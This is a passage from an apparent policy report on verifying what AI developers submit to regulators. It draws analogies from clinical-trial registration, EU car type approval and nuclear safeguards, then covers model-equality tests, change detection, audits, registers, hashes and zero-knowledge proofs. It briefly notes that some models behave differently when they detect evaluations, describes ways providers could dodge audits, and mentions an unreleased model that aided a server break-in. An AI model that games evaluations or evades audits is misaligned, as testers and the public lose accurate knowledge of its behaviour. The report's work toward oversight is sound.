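The register itself is incomplete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covered 1,091 trials that reached their main completion date between 2014 and 2017, and researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. US law also leaves out many registered trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 British trials with overdue results by the World Health Organization's standard of good practice, but only four that counted as overdue under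 US law. Four is probably too low, because a court had recently extended the law to older trials and the tracking software hadn't been updated, but a check for legal breaches alone would still have missed most of the overdue results.

### Fewer successes after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changes what researchers report. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart and lung institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

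Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials before publication and all of the later ones. Without registration, researchers who measure heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and deaths can choose the main outcome after seeing the data. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the one the researchers had named as the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose afterwards, they could have presented 12 to 14 of the 25 trials as successes, depending on how many of the 12 overlap with the two that succeeded on their named outcome. That range, 48% to 56%, is almost the same as the success rate before 2000.

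This is a before-and-after comparison, and registration wasn't the only thing that changed. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. The institute also became directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. Because the later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, no analysis of these 55 trials can separate the effect of registration from the effect of the date, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show causation.

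Tougher competition doesn't explain the fall, because researchers compared treatments with placebo about equally often in both periods. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. The 12 trials with a positive secondary result are the most persuasive evidence, because they show directly how much room for choice registration removed. Registration probably caused some of the fall, but not all of it.

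### Cars that the authority picks

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval for each type of car rather than each individual car. It submits one or more vehicles that represent the type, and a testing laboratory examines them on behalf of a national authority. The carmaker can apply in any member state, and the approval is valid in all of them.

The maker therefore chooses both the sample and the examiner. It has a strong incentive to send a carefully prepared car, for example one with well-worn-in parts, so even an honest test may be a poor guide to the cars that customers drive. European rules deal with this partly through production checks, in which the authority verifies that cars leaving the factory match the approved type. In-service tests also check whether cars that people have been driving still meet the limits after normal wear.

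For years, carmakers did much of the in-service testing themselves and reported the results to the approval authority. The country that had approved a car was also largely responsible for making sure it complied with the rules, although that country had little to gain from embarrassing a company that brought it business.

In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. In normal driving the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. Choosing the test cars at random wouldn't have exposed this, because every car sold had the same software as the cars tested. Researchers found the problem by measuring exhaust gases on the road, where the software didn't detect a test. AI testers face a similar difficulty with models that behave differently when they seem to detect an evaluation.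 Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that some of its models do this.

The EU's new vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, has applied since September 2020. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with 2 million new registrations has to test at least 50. The authority that picks these vehicles needn't be the one that approved them. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. Separate emissions rules from 2018 require the approving authority to do some in-service testing itself instead of relying on the maker's reports.

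Mass production makes even a small sample informative, such as fifty tests among 2 million cars. If a maker specially prepared the approval car, every car at the dealership will differ from it, so the authority needs to test only one to detect this. If a fault affects a random 10% of cars, ten tests have a 65% chance of finding at least one faulty car. But fifty tests are too few to cover every type on sale, so authorities have to choose which to examine.

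Released AI models should be even easier to sample than cars, because copies of a snapshot are identical, while cars from the same production line differ slightly. Downloading an open-weight model is equivalent to buying a car from a dealer. But when a company sells access to a model through its own servers, the tester never has the model itself. The company can see which account each question comes from and could send that account's questions to a different version.

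Authorities also can't buy AI models that aren't on general sale, such as a research model that only the developer's staff use or a preview sold to a few approved partners, as with Mythos 5.1. The car rules tolerate this gap because a prototype in a company's garage endangers few people. It is much less safe to assume the same of an AI model that can break into other companies' computers.

### From declared to undeclared nuclear material

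Nuclear inspectors had to solve the problem of undeclared items. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors weigh, measure and seal it.

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly verified what countries had declared. The agreements already gave the agency the right to check that declarations were complete, but inspectors went to declared facilities and had little information about other sites. Iraq passed these inspections. All its declared reactor fuel was present at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly.

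After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN resolution gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq had built major facilities at sites it had never declared, and had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine reason to enter. The earlier inspections had been accurate about the declared fuel, but people had wrongly taken them as evidence about the whole country. Readers make the same mistake when they treat a good report on a developer's flagship model as a report on the developer.

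The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Besides nuclear material, countries that accept it must declare things such as uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit other places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. The agency can compare each extra declaration with the others, so a country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no centrifuges will have to explain where the parts went.

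The protocol is voluntary, though about 140 countries have brought it into force. The agency's yearly conclusion about a country depends on whether it has done so. For a country with only an ordinary agreement, the agency concludes that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. For a country that also has the protocol, the agency can conclude, once it has done enough checking, that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. A government institute that tests AI models could easily make the same distinction in its own reports.

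South Africa was the hardest test of completeness because inspectors had to reconstruct its past production. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, but President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993. The inspectors had to check whether the list included all the highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made, since a hidden reserve could have been used to build a new bomb.

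They could do this because enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% of the type that bombs need, uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits it into a small amount of product rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with less than it started with. If F is the weight of uranium that went in, and f, p and w are the uranium-235 fractions of the feed, product and tails, the weight of the product is

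P = F × (f − w) / (p − w).

Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into 90% enriched product, and the tails contain 0.45% uranium-235. It must have made about 291 kilograms of product. If the country declares 200 kilograms, inspectors know that it left out roughly 91, even though they have never seen them.

The method is sensitive to small errors. If the tails in this made-up example really contain 0.40%, the plant made 347 kilograms. A mistake of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the tails could hide 56 kilograms, enough for at least one bomb.

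South Africa's plant had closed in 1990, but its operating records survived, and the government let the inspectors study them and interview former staff. The first calculations left some uranium-235 unaccounted for. The inspectors rechecked the plant's daily records and refined their estimates. In 1993 the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with the uranium that had gone in, but because of measurement errors, it couldn't guarantee that nothing was missing.

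The government also wanted the inspectors to succeed, because it had given up its bombs and hoped to regain international trust. A less willing country could have burned the logbooks, although their absence would have been a strong warning. The method is much better at confirming an honest declaration than at uncovering the truth behind a dishonest one.

AI training also depends on a scarce physical input, advanced chips, which run for weeks in large data centres. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had and how long they ran could compare the total chip time with the time needed for the training runs the developer declared. A large unexplained remainder would suggest an undeclared model.

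The comparison with uranium is weaker in several ways. Tails sit in drums for decades and anyone can measure them again, whereas a finished training run leaves only files that the developer controls. The same chips also run models for customers, so a developer could attribute the missing hours to ordinary business. And the amount of uranium a bomb needs stays the same, while developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power. Chip records could plausibly reveal a hidden run of 10^26 operations but miss a small model tuned for hacking.

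### Industries without a second record

Other industries concealed risks for much longer because outsiders had nothing to check their statements against. According to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), tobacco companies hid evidence of harm and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years, and AI developers will probably face similar incentives. The public saw most of the tobacco companies' internal research only in the 1990s, when lawsuits and leaks exposed millions of pages.

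Ezell and Bucknall sort such behaviour into four types in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drawing on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals. The descriptions are theirs, and the AI examples come from earlier cases or are invented.

| Type of practice | What the company does | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influences what research happens, and how | Never tests whether an in-house model evades monitoring |
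| Information visibility | Controls who sees the results, inside and outside the company | Gives a model to American testers but not British ones |
| Perceived credibility | Shapes how far people trust the evidence | Dismisses a critical outside test as unrealistic |
| Information acknowledgment | Avoids or limits recognition of a risk | Publishes alarming scores and concludes, without explaining why, that the model is safe |

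The problem with selective submission is mostly that oversight bodies can't see what was left out, and the FDA's files and South Africa's logbooks helped with that. But neither could reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of remedies include compulsory experiments, outside risk assessments, limits on confidentiality, and protection for people who report risks.

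The chemical industry shows that a reporting duty may achieve little when only the company knows what it has found. Since 1977, US law has required chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly about evidence that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1991, the agency offered to cap the penalties for companies that searched their files and handed over anything they should already have reported. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

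## How outsiders can detect a missing or substituted model

The chemical companies knew which studies they had withheld and only needed a reason to hand them over. An outsider who can't offer an AI developer a similar deal has to rely on a model's answers, the developer's published results, and any traces of unannounced models. An outsider can use this evidence to notice fairly easily that a service has switched models, but will find it much harder to notice that a developer has left out some test results. A model that nobody outside the company has heard of is the hardest to detect.

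### Comparing a service with a reference copy

People who buy access to a model over the internet can see its answers to their prompts, but they can't inspect the model itself. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so different answers to the same prompt don't mean that different models wrote them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by comparing whole batches of answers. Their method is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. It needs a reference copy of the model, such as the files Meta publishes for its Llama models, and has five steps:

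1. Choose some prompts. The researchers mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the service, using the same settings. That makes 250 from each.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Combine these counts into a distance between the two batches.
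5. Find out how large the distance gets by chance, by repeatedly comparing two batches that both come from the reference copy. If the service's distance is larger than 95% of these, conclude that the service differs.

The distance is

D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service),

where S is the average share of matching positions. Suppose two reference answers match at 20% of positions, two answers from the service match at 24%, and one of each matches at 18%. D is then 0.20 + 0.24 − 0.36, or 0.08. If the service runs the reference model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.

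In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for models with a hidden watermark in their text or models run with less precise numbers to save money. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected a swap between the large and small versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, with a stricter 1% false alarm rate. Eleven services differed from Meta's published model, when fewer than one false alarm would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses his role, and anyone can rerun the tests with the published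 code.

### Honest differences and partial swaps

A difference doesn't prove a swap, because companies choose their own settings for randomness and repetition, and many add standing instructions that customers don't see. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the Gao test so that it wouldn't flag these ordinary differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted test never detected a service that used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had already found that the original test did no better than chance when a service used a compressed copy for a fifth of its answers.

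TokenRhythm's own test runs the claimed model on the auditor's computer and calculates how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the service's answers. Changing the settings shifts the probabilities of all the answers together, so the test corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely, since a different model probably wrote some of them.

With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected the swap 42%, 33% and 0% of the time. Its false alarm rate with 200 requests was at most 7% on each of 26 honest services.

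These results are less discouraging for regulators than for customers. A developer that submits one version and releases another would normally use the released version for every answer, which should be much easier to detect than a swap in 10% of answers. But the two versions might be as similar as a model and its previous release, which would make the swap harder to detect.

### Services without a reference copy

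The developers of the most powerful models don't publish them, so outsiders have no reference copies. Outsiders can still compare a service's current answers with its past ones. This can reveal when the model changed, but not whether the first version was the one in the safety report.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored services that return log probabilities, which indicate how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the log probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 for the Gao test.

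Researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, which is mildly reassuring about that company's fixed versions. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

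Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a newer method that needs only a model's text output. They looked for prompts where two words are almost exactly equally likely to begin the model's answer. With randomness turned off, the model should always give the same answer, but on these prompts tiny variations in the computation make it alternate between the two words. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one word clearly more likely, and the other stops appearing. The researchers found at least one such prompt for about three quarters of the 131 services they searched.

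Researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log directly confirmed one. On 29 January, the company had started sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven changes may be real too, but the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or new instructions.

Resellers of closed models are easier to check, because an auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 services from three unofficial resellers this way. Eleven failed an identity check, and another three gave answers substantially different from the official ones. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Researchers had used such resellers in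 at least 187 papers, so some published safety results may describe a different model from the one they name.

A government tester that examined a model before launch is better placed than other outsiders to detect a substitution, because it could save several hundred of the model's answers and compare them with answers from the public service after launch. The developer would have to tell the tester about any new filters or instructions, since these could change the answers even if the model stayed the same. The tester should include some dangerous requests in its sample, because a match on ordinary text wouldn't show that the model responds identically to a request for help with a cyberattack.

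### Keeping the audit questions secret

All these tests assume that a service treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues warn that this assumption is weakest for well-known benchmark questions. An auditor can reduce the risk by writing new questions that resemble ordinary use and asking each only once, as TokenRhythm's test does.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger safeguard, but the provider has to take part. The auditor and the provider first agree on a long list of questions, for example 2,000. The provider answers all of them and locks in its answers. The auditor then retrieves perhaps 400 answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without revealing to its owner which ones, so the provider can't give those 400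 special treatment. The auditor also includes some questions for which it already knows the model's true answers, so it can catch false ones.

The researchers calculated how well this would work for audits of racial or other bias in simple prediction models. For a model that predicts rearrest, a provider that wanted to hide half of the racial gap would have to falsify 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 known answers, the auditor's chance of catching the falsification would rise from 68% to 90%. The safeguard would help much less when one group was small. For a model that detects hate speech, the chance would rise only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

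They haven't tested the method on chatbots. A provider would also know the full list of 2,000 questions, so the audit would reveal little about how the model behaves on anything else.

### Signs that results are missing

Outsiders can't question a test result they never see, but its omission may distort the pattern of the remaining results. One possible sign is a cluster of scores just on the favourable side of a threshold. In a hypothetical case, developers must add costly safeguards to any model that scores 50 or more on a hacking test, and 16 published scores fall between 48 and 51. Fourteen of them are 48 or 49, and only two are 50 or 51. If scores near the threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this favourable to developers would occur about once in 480 times.

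The developers may have rerun the test until they got a lucky score, or they may have made each model safer until it passed and then stopped. In the second case, the threshold would have worked as intended. Retesting the models with new questions would help distinguish the two, because scores that were low by luck should rise on average.

Another sign is that a developer reported a benchmark for one model but not for the next. Developers can have good reasons to drop a benchmark, such as leaked questions or every new model scoring close to 100%. An omission is more suspicious if the previous score left plenty of room for improvement and competitors still report the test. If the questions are public, outsiders can run the benchmark on the new model, although many companies' terms of service restrict this. A much worse score than the previous model's would suggest that the developer left the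 result out because it was bad.

A developer's results can also contain too few failures. Safety tests make mistakes, so even a sound model should fail some of them. If a sound model fails each of 20 independent tests with probability 0.1, it should fail two on average, and the chance that it passes all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

About one honest developer in eight would therefore have no failures, so having none is far too little evidence on its own to accuse a developer. Suppose all models are sound and one developer in ten drops every failure. A developer with 20 passes and no failures would then have a 48% chance of being one that drops failures. That would justify asking for the full list of tests, but not imposing a fine.

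| Tests published | Chance of no failures if a sound model fails 10% of tests | Chance of no failures if it fails 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% |

The evidence gets much stronger with more tests, but developers typically publish only a few safety tests per model, and those often aren't independent. If the 20 tests were four groups of five, and the tests within each group always passed or failed together, the chance of passing all 20 would rise from 12% to 66%.

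The calculation also requires the failure rate for sound models, which hardly anyone has measured for AI safety tests. As the table shows, 50 passes in a row would be very suspicious if that rate were 10% but unremarkable if it were 2%.

Pooling results from many developers is hard, so it doesn't easily solve this. The antidepressant researchers could combine 74 trials because every trial measured how much a drug reduced depression compared with placebo. AI developers may each report something different, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how many hacking tasks it solves. Many also don't publish a pass mark, so there is no threshold at which scores could cluster. For now, these methods are mainly useful for deciding which developers to question.

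### Matching public traces with submitted models

An outsider can use reconciliation to find a missing model, which means comparing two independent records of the same activity and looking for items that appear in only one. One record is the list of models the developer submitted. The outsider builds the other from public traces of the developer's models, works out which names refer to the same model, and removes every model on the submitted list. Any models left over need an explanation.

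| Trace | Documented case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous leaderboard entries | Meta's 27 private variants in early 2025 | Outsiders have to guess who made them |
| Research results | The unreleased OpenAI model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts | The developer chooses what to publish |
| Release notes | Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model | They cover only announced changes |
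| Incident reports | The unreleased OpenAI model that helped break into Hugging Face's servers | They appear only after something goes wrong |
| Leaked documents | Claude Mythos in March 2026 | They depend on an accident |
| Court records | GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India | They may appear years later |

Listings of models for sale are the easiest evidence to collect. OpenRouter's list had 813 entries when Chauvin and colleagues downloaded it in 2025, and a simple program could check it every day for new ones. But a listing wouldn't reveal a new version sold under an old name.

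The Mythos leak is the clearest case of a trace exposing an unannounced model. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. They included a draft announcement that described Mythos as the company's most powerful model and warned of serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model and that some customers were already testing it. It announced Mythos 12 days later.

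The draft also used the name "Capybara", apparently for the same model, so anyone matching models by name alone would have counted two missing models instead of one.

The leak doesn't show that Anthropic withheld Mythos from an oversight body. The UK institute received it before release and may already have had it in March. Likewise, the other cases in the table reveal models or uses that the public didn't know about, but not whether the developer had told a government tester in confidence. Governments mostly keep their lists of submitted models secret, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model they discover was submitted. A regulator has the list and could check in an afternoon.

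Two sets of traces can also give a rough estimate of how many models appear in neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose leaderboards reveal 12 of a developer's unreleased models and research papers reveal 10, with six appearing in both. The papers include half of the models on the leaderboards (6 of 12), so they probably include about half of all the unreleased models, which suggests a total of about 20. The two sources together reveal 16 different models, so about four remain unseen.

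The estimate assumes that appearing in one source makes a model no more or less likely to appear in the other. A developer's most impressive models probably appear in both, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out models that had no chance of appearing in either source.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report models that leave no public trace. They can also report that a developer ran a test and dropped the result, which outsiders can rarely prove from published scores. Even a short tip that names a model or a test gives a regulator something specific to ask for.

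Former employees helped bring the GPT-4 case to light. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a former employee testified in 2026 that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had evaluated it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, had made a similar allegation in The New York Times in 2024. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the deployment was one of the concerns that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

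This was a failure of internal oversight, since OpenAI had no legal duty at the time to submit the model to a government. The public also learned of it too late to affect the launch, because the court heard the testimony more than three years after OpenAI publicly released GPT-4.

Whistleblowing is more likely when many people know about an unreported model. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If only five know, the chance is about 5%. A company that restricts access to its most sensitive models for good security reasons therefore also makes whistleblowing less likely.

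Employees may not realise that anything is missing. An engineer who uses an in-house model every day probably doesn't know which models the company's lawyers reported to California. A regulator could tell staff at each company which models it has on file, so that they could notice if any were missing.

Speaking up can also put employees at financial or legal risk. Vox reported in 2024 that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the condition. California's legal protection for employees who assess catastrophic risks may not cover someone who only uses an unreported model.

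### Models that leave no trace

If only a developer's own staff use a model, outsiders can't send it questions, and they may have no leaderboard entries or papers to examine for gaps. They might suspect the model exists if the company's other products suddenly improved, but better training methods or more computing power could also explain that. Unless an employee discloses it, someone would have to inspect the company's internal records to find the model, such as records of how it used its computing power.

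## Registers, commitments and proofs

An inspector can rely on a developer's internal records only if the developer made them before it knew its test results and can't rewrite them afterwards. Developers can meet both conditions with registers and digital fingerprints. They can also prove that a particular model produced a particular test result. But all of these methods need the developer's cooperation, and most can ensure only that the submitted information is correct, not that it is complete.

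### Registering models when training starts

A register is a list, kept by an outside body, in which each model has a permanent identifier. The timing of registration matters most. A developer that registers models only at release has already seen their test results and leaves out every model it keeps in-house. If it instead registers each training run on the day the run starts, it does not yet know how capable or dangerous the model will be. An abandoned run keeps its identifier, and a version tuned from an earlier model gets its own identifier and a link to the earlier model's entry.

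The most detailed proposal, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), would require developers to register powerful models before public deployment and to confirm or update the entries twice a year. Each entry would include the computing power used, the training data, the security measures and the test results. Developers that failed to register would pay a share of their turnover as a fine, and companies using a model would have to check that it was registered.

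To limit paperwork, developers could group models into families and maintain information only on the most capable ones. Under these rules, the made-up developer with twelve models might file a full entry for the best of its four public chat models and nothing for the research model that solved 63 of 100 hacking tasks. McKernon and colleagues chose a light design because they feared that heavy reporting would slow development. But an entry at the start of training could also be light, since it needs only a number, a date, a parent model and the planned computing power.

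| Register or reporting rule | What it covers | When the entry is due |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, from 2019 | Algorithmic tools that city agencies use | Once the tool is in use |
| China, from 2021 | Algorithms that generate content or can sway public opinion | Within 10 days of publication |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | During training, or while the developer is planning it |
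| EU notification of general-purpose models | Models above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Systems in listed fields such as hiring | Before sale, once the postponed duties apply |

No register in operation seems to give every large training run a number when it begins. The revoked US order came closest to this, because its reporting covered planned training. Among the rules in force, the EU notification can be due before training ends, but it mostly exempts in-house models.

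An oversight body can use a register to check for missing reports by comparing the reports it receives with the register's entries. But the register can't show that the developer entered every model.

### Fingerprints that fix a model and a test plan

A developer could register "model 7" and later attach that name to a different file. A cryptographic hash prevents this by turning any file, from a single word to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The fingerprint for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the one for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file that matches it.

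A fingerprint doesn't reveal the file, but anyone can test a guess. If the file contains only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, a reader can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer therefore adds a long random number before hashing and reveals it later along with the score.

To make a commitment, the developer sends the fingerprint to a log run by someone else. If each log entry also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, nobody can delete or edit an old entry without changing all the later ones.

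Suppose a developer logs ten variants of a model, A to J, on 1 March, along with a plan for testing them. The plan names 100 hacking tasks and a scoring method. In May the developer releases variant G and reports that it solved 12 tasks. An auditor with access to G can hash the file, find the matching entry and confirm that the model has not changed since March. The auditor can check the test plan in the same way. The log also lists the other nine variants but contains no results for them.

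| What the developer does | What the log reveals |
|---|---|
| Reports G and leaves out the other nine variants | Nine entries that need an explanation |
| Retrains G in April and releases it under the same name | The released file doesn't match the entry |
| Drops 20 difficult tasks from the plan in April | The new plan doesn't match the entry |
| Files ten test plans and reveals the one that suits it | Nine plans that it never opened |
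| Trains an eleventh variant, K, and uses it only in-house | Nothing |
| Tests 50 variants in February and logs the ten best in March | Nothing |

The nine missing results may have innocent explanations, such as a crashed training run, but a regulator now knows which variants to ask about. It also knows that G was one of at least ten candidates, so it can correct for the chance that G's score was lucky.

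If the developer tried to release K, the auditor would notice that K had no log entry from before the tests. But as long as K stays in-house, nobody has a file to compare with the log. Commitments therefore ensure that what the developer logged is correct and that nothing in the log is left out, but not that the developer logged everything.

### Filing test plans in advance

A filed test plan can also state in advance how results will be interpreted. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist for reports on chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer committed to that interpretation before testing, publicly or to a credible third party. This advance filing is voluntary, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it.

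*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that advance filing is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try many versions of a test and report the best. It is responding to sceptics who call filing pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Low costs do make selective reporting tempting, but they also make it easier to try a test in private before filing the plan.

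Filing the plan before the model exists prevents this. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 set-ups of their experiment on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they filed the full plan for models not yet released. The plan specified which future models would count, so the researchers couldn't skip one that gave unwelcome results. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was the main test, and five later models were follow-ups.

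A developer could do something similar by filing its safety tests on the day it registers a training run. The start date in the register would show that it hadn't yet tried the tests on the finished model.

A plan also needs a rule against retracting results. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, fixed its test data, scoring and stopping rules in advance, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. Under such a rule, an AI developer could correct a faulty result by adding a new entry next to it, but couldn't delete the original.

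### Proving that a model produced a result

A fingerprint identifies the model that a developer says it tested, but the developer could still have invented the score. An auditor with a copy of the model could rerun the test, but many developers won't hand one over. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. As Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain, it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, it works roughly like this:

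1. The developer commits to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.
2. The auditor sends the test questions.
3. The developer runs the model and records every intermediate number in the calculation.
4. Software encodes these numbers as polynomials and commits to them. If the calculation contains an error, some of the polynomials won't satisfy the equations they should.
5. The software checks the equations at random points.

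A few random checks are enough because two different polynomials have the same value at very few points, at most 1,000 if their degree is 1,000. If the software picks at random from 2^124 possible points, a false calculation will almost certainly fail the check. The points come from a hash of the developer's own commitments, so the developer can't choose ones where a false calculation would pass. Additional random numbers mask the weights.

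*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the auditor first announces what it will measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the model. The auditor chooses the questions only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them.

These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues built a system for models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *zkComposer* (2026) measured its proving time at 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens (word fragments), about 1,560 times as long as the model took to generate them.

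In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the calculations of a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, which took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The largest model whose calculations have been proved in published work appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic did this with FlashProve, a system Solberg describes. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as ordinary software takes to read the same text.

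| System | Largest model, in parameters | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | About 0.1 billion | 148 seconds for 64 tokens | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

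*Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and concluded that they cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. That is too pessimistic for audits, though it may still be true for a service that has to prove every answer to every customer. FlashProve's default proof covers one token of output, which is all a multiple-choice question needs. At the published speed, one GPU would take about 2.6 hours to prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each.

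Proofs of longer tests are much less practical. A trial in which a model spends hours trying to break into a network can produce far more text than the 16,384 tokens that Sable has handled at once. Developers could reduce the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. Its method reveals some of the weights with each check, so it doesn't suit a developer that wants to keep them secret.

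### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations run on a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that vary from one machine to another. Sable's copy of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. Small differences can add up over a long task, so a safety result proven for the copy applies only approximately to the model customers use, unless the developer serves them the copy.

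Song proposes checking random samples of the original calculation instead, with an allowance for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Reducing the share a provider could skip to 10% would make the proof require about 6.6 times the resources.

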